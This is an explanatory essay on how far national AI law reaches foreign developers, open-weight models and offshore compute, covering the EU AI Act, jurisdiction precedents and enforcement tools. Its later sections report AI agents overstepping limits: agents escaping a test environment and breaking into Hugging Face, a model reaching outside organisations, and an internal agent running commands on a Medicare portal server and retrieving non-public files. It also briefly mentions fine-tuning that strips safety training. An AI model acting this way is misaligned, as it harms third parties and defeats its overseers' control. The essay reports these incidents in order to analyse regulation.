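# Whether national AI regulation reaches informal developer norms, open-weight models and computing power abroad

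## What the claim says and the terms it uses

National AI regulation is the law a state uses to control how people and companies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Like most law, it applies to something within the state's power, such as a place, a company, a market or a shipment. Critics argue that for the most capable AI systems, such law misses too much: the unwritten safety practices of developers, models that anyone can download, and computing power in one country that is used from another. Whether they are right depends partly on facts and partly on what it means for a law to reach something.

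Qwen is a family of AI models from the Chinese company Alibaba. *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report published in the Irish Times, cites two people with direct knowledge who said Alibaba trained its latest models in data centres in South-east Asia. The aim was to use Nvidia's best chips, which US rules keep out of China. Chinese companies typically leased the capacity from non-Chinese owners, which US rules allowed at the time. Many developers outside China have adopted Qwen because they can download it for free.

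So the company is in China, the chips may be in Malaysia, and the finished model may be on a laptop in Portugal. China's government has a hold on the company, Malaysia's on the building and Portugal's on the owner of the laptop. The US government appears nowhere on the route, yet it has a hold on the chips because an American company designed them. (The two sources are unnamed and Alibaba did not respond to questions, so the story is credible rather than established.)

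### Models, weights and compute

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks competently, such as writing, translating and programming, whereas an older kind of system might only score loan applications. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) attributes this generality to training in which a language model learns by filling in missing words across a huge body of text, with no particular task to guide it. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, so last year's frontier model may not be one today.

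A model's weights are the long list of numbers that hold what it has learned, and they are stored in ordinary files. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) published six models from a university in Abu Dhabi. The weights take up 2.2 gigabytes for the smallest model, designed for phones, and 758 gigabytes for the largest, meant for servers with several chips. Anyone who has the files and the architecture (the description of how the numbers fit together) can run and change the model without asking the developer.

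An open-weight model is one whose weights the developer publishes for download, whether or not it releases anything else. The K2 Team also released its training data, code and logs, and remarks that other developers of open-weight models rarely do. People use a hosted model over the internet while its weights stay on the servers of the provider or another host. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) treats dependence as the difference that matters to regulators, because a person who has the weights can run and adapt the model without continuing to need a central provider.

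One model can be both. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 26 July, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). K3 was close to the frontier. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) places it second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one test of knowledge work. For those ten days the public could use K3 only as a hosted model, so Moonshot could turn customers away. Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*, which relays a report by The Information, says the company closed new subscriptions within 48 hours because it was short of chips. After 26 July Moonshot could not stop anyone with a copy from using the model. Few people can run K3 at home, though, because it has 2.8 trillion parameters (here, another word for weights),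 and Moonshot reportedly tells customers who host it to connect at least 64 server chips.

Training produces the weights. Running a model, which engineers call inference, uses the finished weights to answer a request. The two can happen in different countries, and the training data can be much larger than the weights. Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips* reports that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025, each with fifteen hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data for about 300 rented servers, and the engineers planned to take the finished model home. By comparison, the weights of the largest K2 model would fit on one of those drives. Inference also makes different demands on chips than training does. The Irish Times reported that most Chinese groups preferred Nvidia's products for training and were turning to domestic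 chips for inference.

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. Gomes cites an experiment in which Qi and colleagues used it to undo a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents.

Compute means the chips, and also the calculations that run on them. Legislators who want to single out the biggest models need a number for it, and the usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer, which they add up over the whole of training. A common rule of thumb gives the total:

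training FLOP ≈ 6 × (weights in use per token) × (tokens of training data)

A token is a word or a piece of one. The six consists of about two operations to use each weight, a multiplication and an addition, and about four to work out how to adjust it. The largest K2 model uses 23.6 billion of its weights for any one token and went through 15.1 trillion tokens in its first and longest stage of training. That makes roughly 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and the next stage adds about an eighth. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP, and the European Commission's guidelines treat 10^23 as one sign that a model is general-purpose. K2's largest model falls between the two thresholds, at a fifth to a quarter of the upper one, although in its makers' own tests it ranks first or second among five recent open-weight models on most programming and agentic benchmarks. Kimi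 K3, which uses 104 billion weights per token, would cross the upper threshold after about 16 trillion tokens.

### The argument and who disputes it

The critics' claim can be set out in four steps:

1. National law binds through a tie to territory, persons, markets or goods.
2. Much of what determines the risk from frontier AI lies in developers' informal norms, in published weights and in compute abroad.
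3. These things escape such ties.
4. So national regulation misses much of the risk.

The first premise is close to a truism, but it leaves the state with more power than it seems to. Only authority based on territory stops at the border. A state can also bind its own companies wherever they work, set conditions for anyone who wants to sell to its residents, and impose conditions that still apply to goods after they leave the country. Lawyers call a rule extraterritorial when it applies to conduct or persons outside the state's territory, and such rules are common.

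Governments already use all of these ties to regulate AI. The EU AI Act puts duties on developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU, wherever the developers are based, and a growing number of US states have passed or proposed measures. Older laws on hiring, credit and housing bind companies that use AI for those purposes. US export controls require a licence before listed goods, software or technology, including advanced AI chips, go abroad or to foreign persons. China does not let its technology companies move private data out of the country, which keeps some AI training there. Ordinary civil and criminal liability also applies to people who cause harm with AI.

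The second premise also uses the term "informal norm", which means a practice that developers expect of one another and enforce through criticism, resignations or loss of trust rather than through the courts. Examples include testing a model for dangerous abilities before release and releasing it in stages. Gomes, citing the International AI Safety Report, says that the number of companies publishing written safety frameworks more than doubled during 2025.

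Wang and colleagues give a reason to doubt this premise, although they write about what to regulate, not how far law extends across borders. They argue that risk arises where someone uses a model. The same model poses different dangers when it writes children's stories and when it decides on loans, and what the two uses have in common tends to be technical, such as the model's size or the compute used to train it. Such properties are easy to measure but often poor proxies for harm. If that is right, much of the risk arises at home, among banks, employers and landlords that national law can easily bind. This seems persuasive for harms that have a local user. It helps much less when someone abroad uses a downloaded model to break into computers, because then both the use and the weights are outside the country.

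Gomes has a narrower objection. Qi and colleagues' attack worked on the downloadable Llama-2 and also on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model whose owner sold fine-tuning as a service. On this evidence, a ban on publishing weights would not address the danger from fine-tuning services. The two cases differ, though, because a company that sells fine-tuning can monitor its customers and cut them off.

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. Gomes largely accepts it for published weights, because copies are easy to make and cross borders freely, and he thinks no single jurisdiction is likely to contain them. But he also names people the law can hold liable afterwards, including companies that deploy modified models and platforms that host them. Informal norms are by definition outside the courts' reach, at least until a legislature writes them into a statute.

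US law on computing power has changed. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, told Congress that export controls on physical goods did not cover remote access, which means using chips in someone else's data centre without receiving them. Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech* quotes him in its account of the rule that the US Commerce Department issued in November 2026 to cover remote access. China's foreign ministry called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", which suggests that American law can reach computing power abroad, though a rule can apply on paper and still achieve little.

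Someone who accepts all three premises still has to decide how much counts as "much". Estimates are rare. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The forecast covers only one country and, as far as the figures show, doesn't account for the new rule. These shares are large enough to take seriously, but they measure computing power rather than risk.

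### What it takes for a rule to capture an activity

"Escape" and "miss" each cover several different failures, and much of the quarrel over the third premise comes from people who have different ones in mind. It is clearer to ask whether a rule captures an activity, which it does if the answer to four questions is yes:

1. Does the rule apply to the activity?
2. Can the authority find out about it?
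3. Can the authority compel the actor?
4. Does compelling the actor change the outcome?

Suppose a country bans a pesticide, and a website abroad goes on selling it to gardeners there. The ban covers sales to anyone in the country, wherever the seller is, so it applies to the website. But the sales are hard to detect, because the parcels are small and labelled "plant food", and customs officers open one in a thousand. If an inspector does identify the seller, she can send a fine, but the company has no office, staff or bank account in the country, and its own government doesn't object to the product. If that government does shut the website down, the gardeners can find another with the same stock the same day.

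The answer to the first question is yes and the answers to the rest are no, at least for that seller. The third answer might well be yes for the parcel carrier or the card company, which both have offices in the country. Capture is therefore a matter of degree and depends on which actor the authority pursues.

The second question can be hard to answer even for a government with intelligence agencies, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows. The Tribune's *Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3* quotes Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He wrote in July 2026 that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The Information reported a week later that Moonshot had trained K3 on capacity from at least two Chinese cloud providers, and both accounts may be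 true.

A third set of facts came out in November. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) summarises financing documents that Bloomberg had seen. According to the documents, Moonshot agreed in August, after K3's release, to rent 32 servers in the western Chinese city of Qingyang. The servers contain chips that nobody may sell to China without a US licence. A drone distributor owns the servers and bought them from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any relationship with the owner, and Bloomberg could not confirm whether anyone had obtained a licence.

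The same affair is also relevant to the third question. Nvidia and Super Micro, which builds the servers, are American companies that US officials can compel, and both deny doing business with the firms in the documents. Those firms are Chinese, and US officials have far less to threaten them with.

Fourth, the only change in the outcome may be the price. If the documents are accurate, US controls did not keep the chips out of Qingyang, but Moonshot agreed to pay about $2 million per server, which Bloomberg puts at roughly 350% above the going rate in the US. A higher price means fewer chips for the same money, so the controls had some effect, though much less than intended. A rule can even raise prices before it exists. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia vetados* (2026), relaying CNBC, describes talks earlier in 2026 about renting Nvidia capacity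 in European data centres, which US controls did not yet cover. One source described a proposal for Moonshot to pay 30 to 50% more up front than a non-Chinese customer would. According to CNBC, the operators and their lenders wanted protection in case a ban came.

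## How a national law applies to developers in other countries

International law leaves a state much freer to make rules about events abroad than to act on those rules there.

Lawyers distinguish between a state's power to make rules, its courts' power to judge people under them, and its officials' power to enforce them by arresting someone, seizing assets or closing an office. French legislators can forbid a company in Texas to sell a product to people in France, and a French court can order the company to pay damages, but French police cannot search the company's office in Austin unless US authorities agree. The power to make rules comes first, because courts and officials cannot act against a developer until a rule covers it.

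### When a state may make rules about conduct abroad

The classic authority is the *Lotus* case. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* hit a Turkish coal ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* docked in Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer who had been on watch, and France objected that only French courts could try him. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, sided with Turkey on its president's casting vote after the judges split six to six.

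Under the judgment, a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, but it may apply its laws and its courts' jurisdiction to people and acts abroad unless a particular rule of international law forbids it. Many lawyers think the second rule is too generous, and later treaties reversed the result for collisions at sea, so today only the ship's flag state or the officer's own country could prosecute him. In practice, governments now defend a law that applies abroad by pointing to a recognised connection with their country.

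Territory is the least controversial basis for applying a national law, and only part of the conduct has to happen in the country, as when someone fires a gun across the border. Nationality allows a state to regulate its own citizens and companies anywhere in the world. States also claim a right to protect themselves against foreigners who forge their currency or spy on them. A government could plausibly invoke this right against a foreigner who uses a model to attack its power grid, but invoking it against someone who only trained the model would be a stretch.

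The most disputed ground for applying a national law abroad is that foreign conduct has effects within the country. In 1945 a US appeals court applied American antitrust law to a Canadian aluminium company that had joined a cartel of European producers based in Switzerland. Judge Learned Hand held that an agreement made abroad was unlawful if the parties intended it to affect imports into the United States and it did affect them. For most foreign trade, Congress later required the effect to be "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable". Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe in *AI regulation* how US and EU authorities adopted this effects-based approach as international cartels grew. South Korea's AI Framework Act likewise covers acts abroad that affect the Korean market or Korean users.

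A legislature may have the power to regulate conduct abroad but not intend to use it. US courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), Australians who had bought an Australian bank's shares in Australia sued over alleged fraud at its Florida subsidiary. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because nothing in the securities statute clearly indicated that it covered purchases on foreign exchanges, even when some of the alleged deception took place in the US. An American AI statute that didn't specify where it applied would therefore probably cover a foreign developer's sales in the US but not its training runs at home.

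Congress can override the presumption. Lancieri and colleagues describe an appeals court ruling that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI emails stored in a European data centre. Congress responded in 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires US-based companies to comply with warrants for data wherever they store it.

### Who falls under the EU AI Act

Article 2 of the EU AI Act expressly lists the people and companies to whom the Act applies. To use the list, one has to know whether the product is a general-purpose model or an "AI system", which is a working application such as a chatbot or a tool that ranks job applicants. The Act sets different duties for models and systems, and one model can be part of thousands of systems.

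The EU AI Act covers a developer of general-purpose models, wherever it is based, once it places a model on the EU market. A developer does this when it first makes the model available in the EU in the course of business, whether for a fee or free of charge. Providing access to the model over the internet counts, as does offering it for download.

The Act can apply to AI systems in more ways than to models. It covers a provider who places a system on the EU market and one who "puts it into service", which includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the Union. It also covers deployers (people and organisations that use a system professionally) in the Union, and providers and deployers in other countries if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". This output clause extends furthest, but it refers only to systems, not models.

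A provider outside the EU must also appoint, in writing, an authorised representative inside it before placing a general-purpose model on the market. The representative checks the technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years and answers requests from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign. This arrangement gives the authorities a contact in the EU, but no power over the provider's assets. The EU adopted these provisions in 2024. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) has since amended parts of the AI Act to simplify how it takes effect.

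### Four cases

A US company that sells access to its model in France has clearly placed the model on the EU market, so it owes the same duties as a French company. If a start-up in Lyon builds the model into a tool that ranks job applicants, the start-up becomes the provider of that system, but the US company keeps its duties for the model.

Suppose instead that the company withholds the model from the EU, and a recruitment firm in Chicago uses it to rank applicants for an employer in Berlin. The employer uses the ranking in the Union, so the Act applies to the recruitment firm as deployer and to whoever made the ranking tool. Recital 22, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, gives a very similar example. (It speaks of output *intended* for use in the Union, which is narrower than the article itself.)

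The output clause covers only systems, so the company that trained the model does not seem to take on the duties for models, such as assessing systemic risk, just because the ranking is used in Berlin. The Commission's guidelines deal with a related case, in which another firm builds the withheld model into a product and sells the product in the EU. The model then counts as being on the market. If the original developer had clearly excluded the EU, the firm that built the product takes on the duties for the model, although it may know little about how the developer trained it. The Act therefore protects the applicant in Berlin more than it addresses the dangers of the model itself.

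A model used only inside the company that built it is even harder for a national law to reach. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, calls it an open question whether the Act covers such use. Internal use can last a long time, as when OpenAI used GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It can also have important effects, because developers use their best models to help design the next ones.

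The Act's text supports arguments both for and against covering models that a company uses only internally. A company whose Dublin office uses an internal assistant is arguably putting a system into service for its own use in the Union. If the model runs in California and staff in Dublin rely on its answers, the output clause may apply too. But the Act exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, as well as research, testing and development before release. Pistillo notes that companies also use internal models in their legal and personnel departments, which would make it hard to argue that the models are solely for research and development. Under Recital 97, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that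 writes much of the code for a company's products might well not meet these conditions.

None of these arguments gives the EU much basis for applying its law when the model, the staff and the output all stay in California. California is better placed, and its Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Harm before release is a practical concern. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites reports from July 2026 of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The UK's AI Security Institute alone recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs.

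The last case is a provider that wants to sell in Europe without following European rules. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, describe ways a provider can arrange its business to comply with the letter of the EU AI Act while defeating its purpose. They call this "avoision", a cross between avoidance and evasion. The motive is to save money, and they cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models and add as much as 17% to development costs.

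In one arrangement, the AI runs outside the EU and gives its output to a person there, who makes a decision that affects people in the EU. The provider can argue that only a human decision reached the EU. Another arrangement replaces the person with ordinary software. AI classifiers outside the EU label the speech, pictures and sounds in a video, a simple rule-based program merges the labels into one, and only that label enters the EU, where it helps people search for videos.

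Training a model abroad might also help a developer avoid EU obligations. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but Yew and colleagues and Lancieri and colleagues regard it as unsettled whether that law covers training outside the EU. Under Recital 106, providers should comply wherever they train. But recitals guide interpretation and do not create duties by themselves, so a court could still disagree.

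A determined court would probably reject the wrappers. Recital 22 gives the prevention of circumvention as a reason for the output clause, and judges who took that seriously would probably disregard the role of an employee who approves whatever the machine suggests. Yew and colleagues also propose that deployers could move their servers out of the EU, but this looks weak because the Act's reach depends on where the deployer is, not where its servers are. They report that Google made a similar argument in Illinois, claiming that the state's biometric privacy law did not cover processing on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address.

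They also found little documented avoision of the AI Act so far and argue largely from other industries. After the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, for example, seed producers used radiation and chemicals to breed plants that had similar qualities but fell outside the rules. This evidence seems enough to show that firms will try to get around the AI Act, but not how often they would succeed.

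### Regulation, evasion and wider regulation

A government that dislikes such an arrangement can widen its law. Lancieri and colleagues describe the process as a game with three moves:

1. The government regulates conduct on its own territory, where it can detect and punish violations most cheaply.
2. Companies comply, leave the market or evade. Evasion here means moving the regulated activity to a laxer country while still hoping to serve customers in the first one.
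3. The government either tolerates the evasion or extends its law to conduct abroad.

A digital service can evade a national law more easily than a car maker can, because customs officers can stop cars at a port. Google, for example, scanned books in the United States, where copyright law has a fair-use defence, and Europeans could search the results without Google having copied the books in Europe. The CLOUD Act and the US rule of November 2026 on remote access are examples of the third move.

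Governments nevertheless extend their laws abroad less often than this would suggest. In the international version of the game, a company can share its gains with a lax country in the form of jobs and exports, which gives that country a reason to stay lax. Ireland's long record of low taxes and light regulation for technology companies is the example that Lancieri and colleagues give. And if many states extend their laws at once, companies face conflicting duties and lose the savings that come from selling one product everywhere. Four outcomes are possible:

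| Outcome | When it arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Several local regimes | Adapting a product is cheap and governments tolerate some evasion | Consumer protection |
| Harmonisation | Differences are costly and governments can agree | Cooperation on merger review |
| One state's rules prevail | Companies prefer a single product and other governments do not object | USB-C chargers |
| Fragmentation | Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost | Rules on online content |

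For AI, the three scholars expect fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, because governments now treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security. The game has no numbers, so legislators cannot use it to work out how strict a law can be before companies leave. It does show that a law's scope can change. A government may close a way around the law that worked a year earlier, if it cares enough and can bear the reaction.

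### The Brussels effect

Firms sometimes follow one strict market's rules worldwide, even where the law doesn't require it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, after the EU's record of setting standards that others follow. If it worked for AI, the limits of Article 2 would matter less, because a developer would apply European safeguards even in countries with no rules.

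The effect should hold when a market is too large to give up, its regulators are competent and strict, and the regulated activity cannot easily move elsewhere. Making two versions must also cost more than making one. Apple's switch to USB-C met these conditions. The EU required the connector only for phones sold in Europe, but Apple used it worldwide from the iPhone 15 onwards, and no other government had a strong enough interest in keeping the Lightning connector to object.

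Whether AI rules change what developers do abroad, as European privacy law did, depends on what the rules require. Schwab and colleagues report disagreement about the EU's AI rules. Christoph argues that companies can comply with the AI Act one market at a time, selling the same model everywhere but giving only European customers the full risk assessments and disclosures. European privacy law, by contrast, forced companies to rebuild the systems that store and process data, and after that, keeping a weaker system for other markets saved nothing. Iradukunda argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models apply to the model itself, so separate versions would be expensive and the code becomes a worldwide baseline for companies that sign it.

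Both seem right about different duties. If a company changes a model to make it refuse help with weapons, it has little reason to train a second version without the change. But a summary of the training data or a file for the regulator is easy to prepare for Europe alone. The Brussels effect should therefore be strongest for the safety measures that concern frontier models. A major caveat is that the code is voluntary.

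What companies have done is less encouraging. Meta responded to European privacy rules by introducing a paid subscription there, so its product differs by region. Google and Meta left China rather than meet some of its requirements, and they have pulled services from other countries, including Canada and Spain, over local rules. Lancieri and colleagues also note that Apple and Meta held back their latest AI models from Europe, citing regulatory uncertainty. These last two cases are weaker evidence about the AI Act than they appear. Apple's stated concern was a competition law, the Digital Markets Act, and it only delayed its AI features, which reached European iPhones in 2025.

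If a company withholds a product from Europe, that can still count as a success for the regulator, because nobody there is exposed to the product's risks through official channels. But withholding it does nothing for people elsewhere, and Europeans also lose its benefits.

### What twenty jurisdictions have enacted

Governments can also copy strict rules into their own law. Schwab and colleagues examined whether this has happened in twenty jurisdictions that influence AI policy but host no frontier developer. They include the EU, France, Japan, the United Kingdom, Kenya, Peru and South Africa. These jurisdictions have to govern models built by foreign companies, so they are a good test of how far national law extends in practice.

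The researchers looked for provisions on assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They worked from original legal texts and policy documents up to 30 July 2026 and recorded a provision as absent only after completing a search for it. The language model Claude Opus helped with about four-fifths of the 587 records, which a researcher then checked against the source. Outside experts reviewed the results for every jurisdiction.

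A review of twenty jurisdictions found 382 relevant provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills. Sixteen of the jurisdictions address at least three of the four subjects. Only 22% of the provisions are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provision of their own. The United Kingdom has twelve binding provisions, all in its laws on online safety and on crime and policing, and none places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model.

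Duties on the developers themselves are rarer. Of 136 provisions on evaluation, six are binding, and only two of those, one in the EU AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act, impose duties on the company that built the model. (The paper's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty, which appears inconsistent with its findings on Korea.) No jurisdiction in the sample outside the EU has a binding requirement in force for providers to report serious incidents.

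Even the EU and South Korea do not cover the same models. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, though the provider can try to rebut this. South Korea's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, with further conditions on whether the model is state of the art and how severe its risks are. A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP would therefore face the EU's stricter duties but fall outside the Korean class.

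The sample behind these counts does not represent the world, because the researchers chose it deliberately. Basing the categories partly on the EU Act also favours the EU. The researchers coded the text of documents rather than the behaviour of companies, so the counts probably understate the pressure on companies in Japan and the United Arab Emirates. A Japanese expert told them that companies read ministry guidance as an instruction to obey, and a bank in the United Arab Emirates risks its licence if it ignores its central bank's non-binding guidance on AI.

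Still, most of these jurisdictions have not enacted a binding duty that could apply to foreign developers. This counts against one version of the critics' claim, that these developers escape mainly because national law cannot apply to them. If that were so, there should be many binding duties with no effect abroad. Some governments may have judged their markets too small for them to make demands of a large American or Chinese company, and others prefer to regulate the banks, platforms and public bodies that use the models. Switzerland has only one relevant instrument, and expert reviewers said this is because it relies on the EU Act applying outside the Union.

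## Ways of enforcing the law against a developer abroad

Even when a law covers a foreign developer, the authority needs a way to enforce it. A company with no staff or money in the country can ignore a fine unless it fears losing customers. Asking a court in the company's home country to collect the fine rarely helps. Courts often enforce foreign judgments in private disputes, such as one over an unpaid bill, but they traditionally don't collect another state's fines or taxes. Treaties make some exceptions, and EU countries collect many of one another's fines.

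Clearview AI, an American company that sells a face-search tool built on photographs from the web, has no office in the EU. The French privacy regulator fined it €20 million in 2022 and another €5.2 million in 2023 because it had not complied. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined it €30.5 million and said it was looking into whether it could hold the company's directors personally liable, which suggests that the earlier fines had not worked.

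### The Yahoo case

In the classic example, two French anti-racism organisations sued Yahoo in Paris in 2000 because people in France could see Nazi memorabilia on its American auction site, and French law forbids displaying such things for sale. Yahoo replied that it could not tell which visitors were French. Three experts advising the court estimated that Yahoo could identify about 70% of them from their internet addresses, and close to 90% if it also asked visitors for their nationality. In November the judge gave Yahoo three months to block French visitors, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (about $13,000) for each day it had not complied.

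Yahoo had a French subsidiary, but the judge ruled that nobody could collect the penalty from it, so the money would have had to come from the US. Yahoo asked a federal court in California to declare the order unenforceable there, and the court did so in 2001 on free-speech grounds. An appeals court threw out Yahoo's lawsuit in 2006 by six votes to five without settling the free-speech question. According to the lead opinion, American courts generally don't enforce foreign fines, and the French organisations had never tried to collect.

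Yet Yahoo had banned Nazi items from its auctions in January 2001, before the penalty would have started. It said the decision had nothing to do with the French case, which is hard to believe entirely, though campaigners in the United States were also pressing the company. France therefore got most of what it wanted without collecting any penalty, but it is unclear how much the court's ruling influenced Yahoo.

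### The options and what they need

A government has other tools besides fines. The table lists them roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

| Measure | What it needs to work |
|---|---|
| Request for information | A penalty for silence, or a company that wants good relations |
| Ban on government purchase | A government that is a customer worth keeping |
| Fine | Money within reach, or a company that wants to go on selling in the country |
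| Exclusion from the market | Customers the developer would miss, and a way to cut off access |
| Order to hosts, app stores or payment firms | A local company that the developer depends on |
| Reversal of a foreign takeover | Power over the buyer, the seller or the people who work for them |
| Sanctions and trade blacklists | A developer that needs the country's banks, suppliers or technology |

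Governments have used several of these methods against AI companies. In January 2025 the Italian privacy regulator questioned the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices a few days later. Such a ban protects the government's own data, but the developer loses little business if the government was not a major customer.

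Orders to local companies can be far more effective. In 2006 the US Congress barred banks and card companies from handling payments for unlawful online gambling. PartyGaming, a poker company in Gibraltar, lost more than half its market value in a day and left the American market.

In 2024, the social network X closed its Brazilian office and refused to name a legal representative. A judge on Brazil's Supreme Court ordered internet providers to block the site and froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company. Elon Musk controls both companies. Within about six weeks, X had named a representative and paid its fines, and Brazilians could use it again. The judge needed no help from an American court because X wanted its Brazilian users back and Starlink had money in the country.

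### The European Commission's powers and their use

The EU has the widest set of powers designed for AI developers. It gained them on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. As WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, lists them, the Commission's AI Office may:

- request information and documents
- obtain access to a model to evaluate it
- require the provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk
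- in serious cases, have the provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model
- impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher

The percentage sets the maximum fine once turnover passes €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. Providers that placed a model on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to make it comply.

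Refusing to cooperate with the European Commission is itself a breach. In The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, says that the Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or blocking an evaluation. Before August, the Commission depended on developers to cooperate voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that OpenAI offered it access to a new cybersecurity model in May. At that point the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, a model that had set off much of the debate about AI hacking, but still could not test it. Anthropic agreed to share Mythos in June.

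The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU waited months to test Mythos following US export control orders, and that an EU official conceded this could happen again. The new powers may not prevent another such delay, because a fine can put pressure on Anthropic but does not give it permission from the US government.

The AI Office made its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date fits better with Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out that week.

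One set of requests asked leading developers how they secure their models, arrange outside evaluations and monitor use after release. According to Mondaq, the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had stayed away from informal talks with the AI Office. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that several Chinese companies also received binding requests. Their answers would be a good test of the system, because some Chinese developers earn little in Europe and have less to lose there than OpenAI does.

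In October Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had lost control of AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, says the AI Office sent its requests because the documents the companies had volunteered were, in its view, insufficient.

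*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in a November follow-up, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. An open letter that month urged EU leaders to move on to evaluations, market removal and fines. As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not gone beyond questions by then.

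Lawyers dispute whether the EU can enforce its AI Act against a developer whose model escapes during testing, since the Act exempts research and testing. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to testing. A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the Commission compares to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Scannell's reading of the exemption seems more natural. But ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions* names GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased successor among the models that attacked Hugging Face. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in Europe, an exemption for testing before release is a weak defence for that model.

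Staffing is another limit. The New Indian Express puts the AI Office at around 125 people. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* counted 140 in June, 40 of whom worked on safety, and WTOP News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported plans for 38 more. However, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine under a draft procedure described in Rijo's *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026), and several kinds of investigative step would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. A few months without a fine are therefore weak evidence of whether the powers will work.

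### The agent in the Australian Medicare portal

Australia had no comparable powers when an OpenAI agent broke into one of its government websites. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released by the government. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June 2026, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, where it found a way to run commands on the server without a password and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

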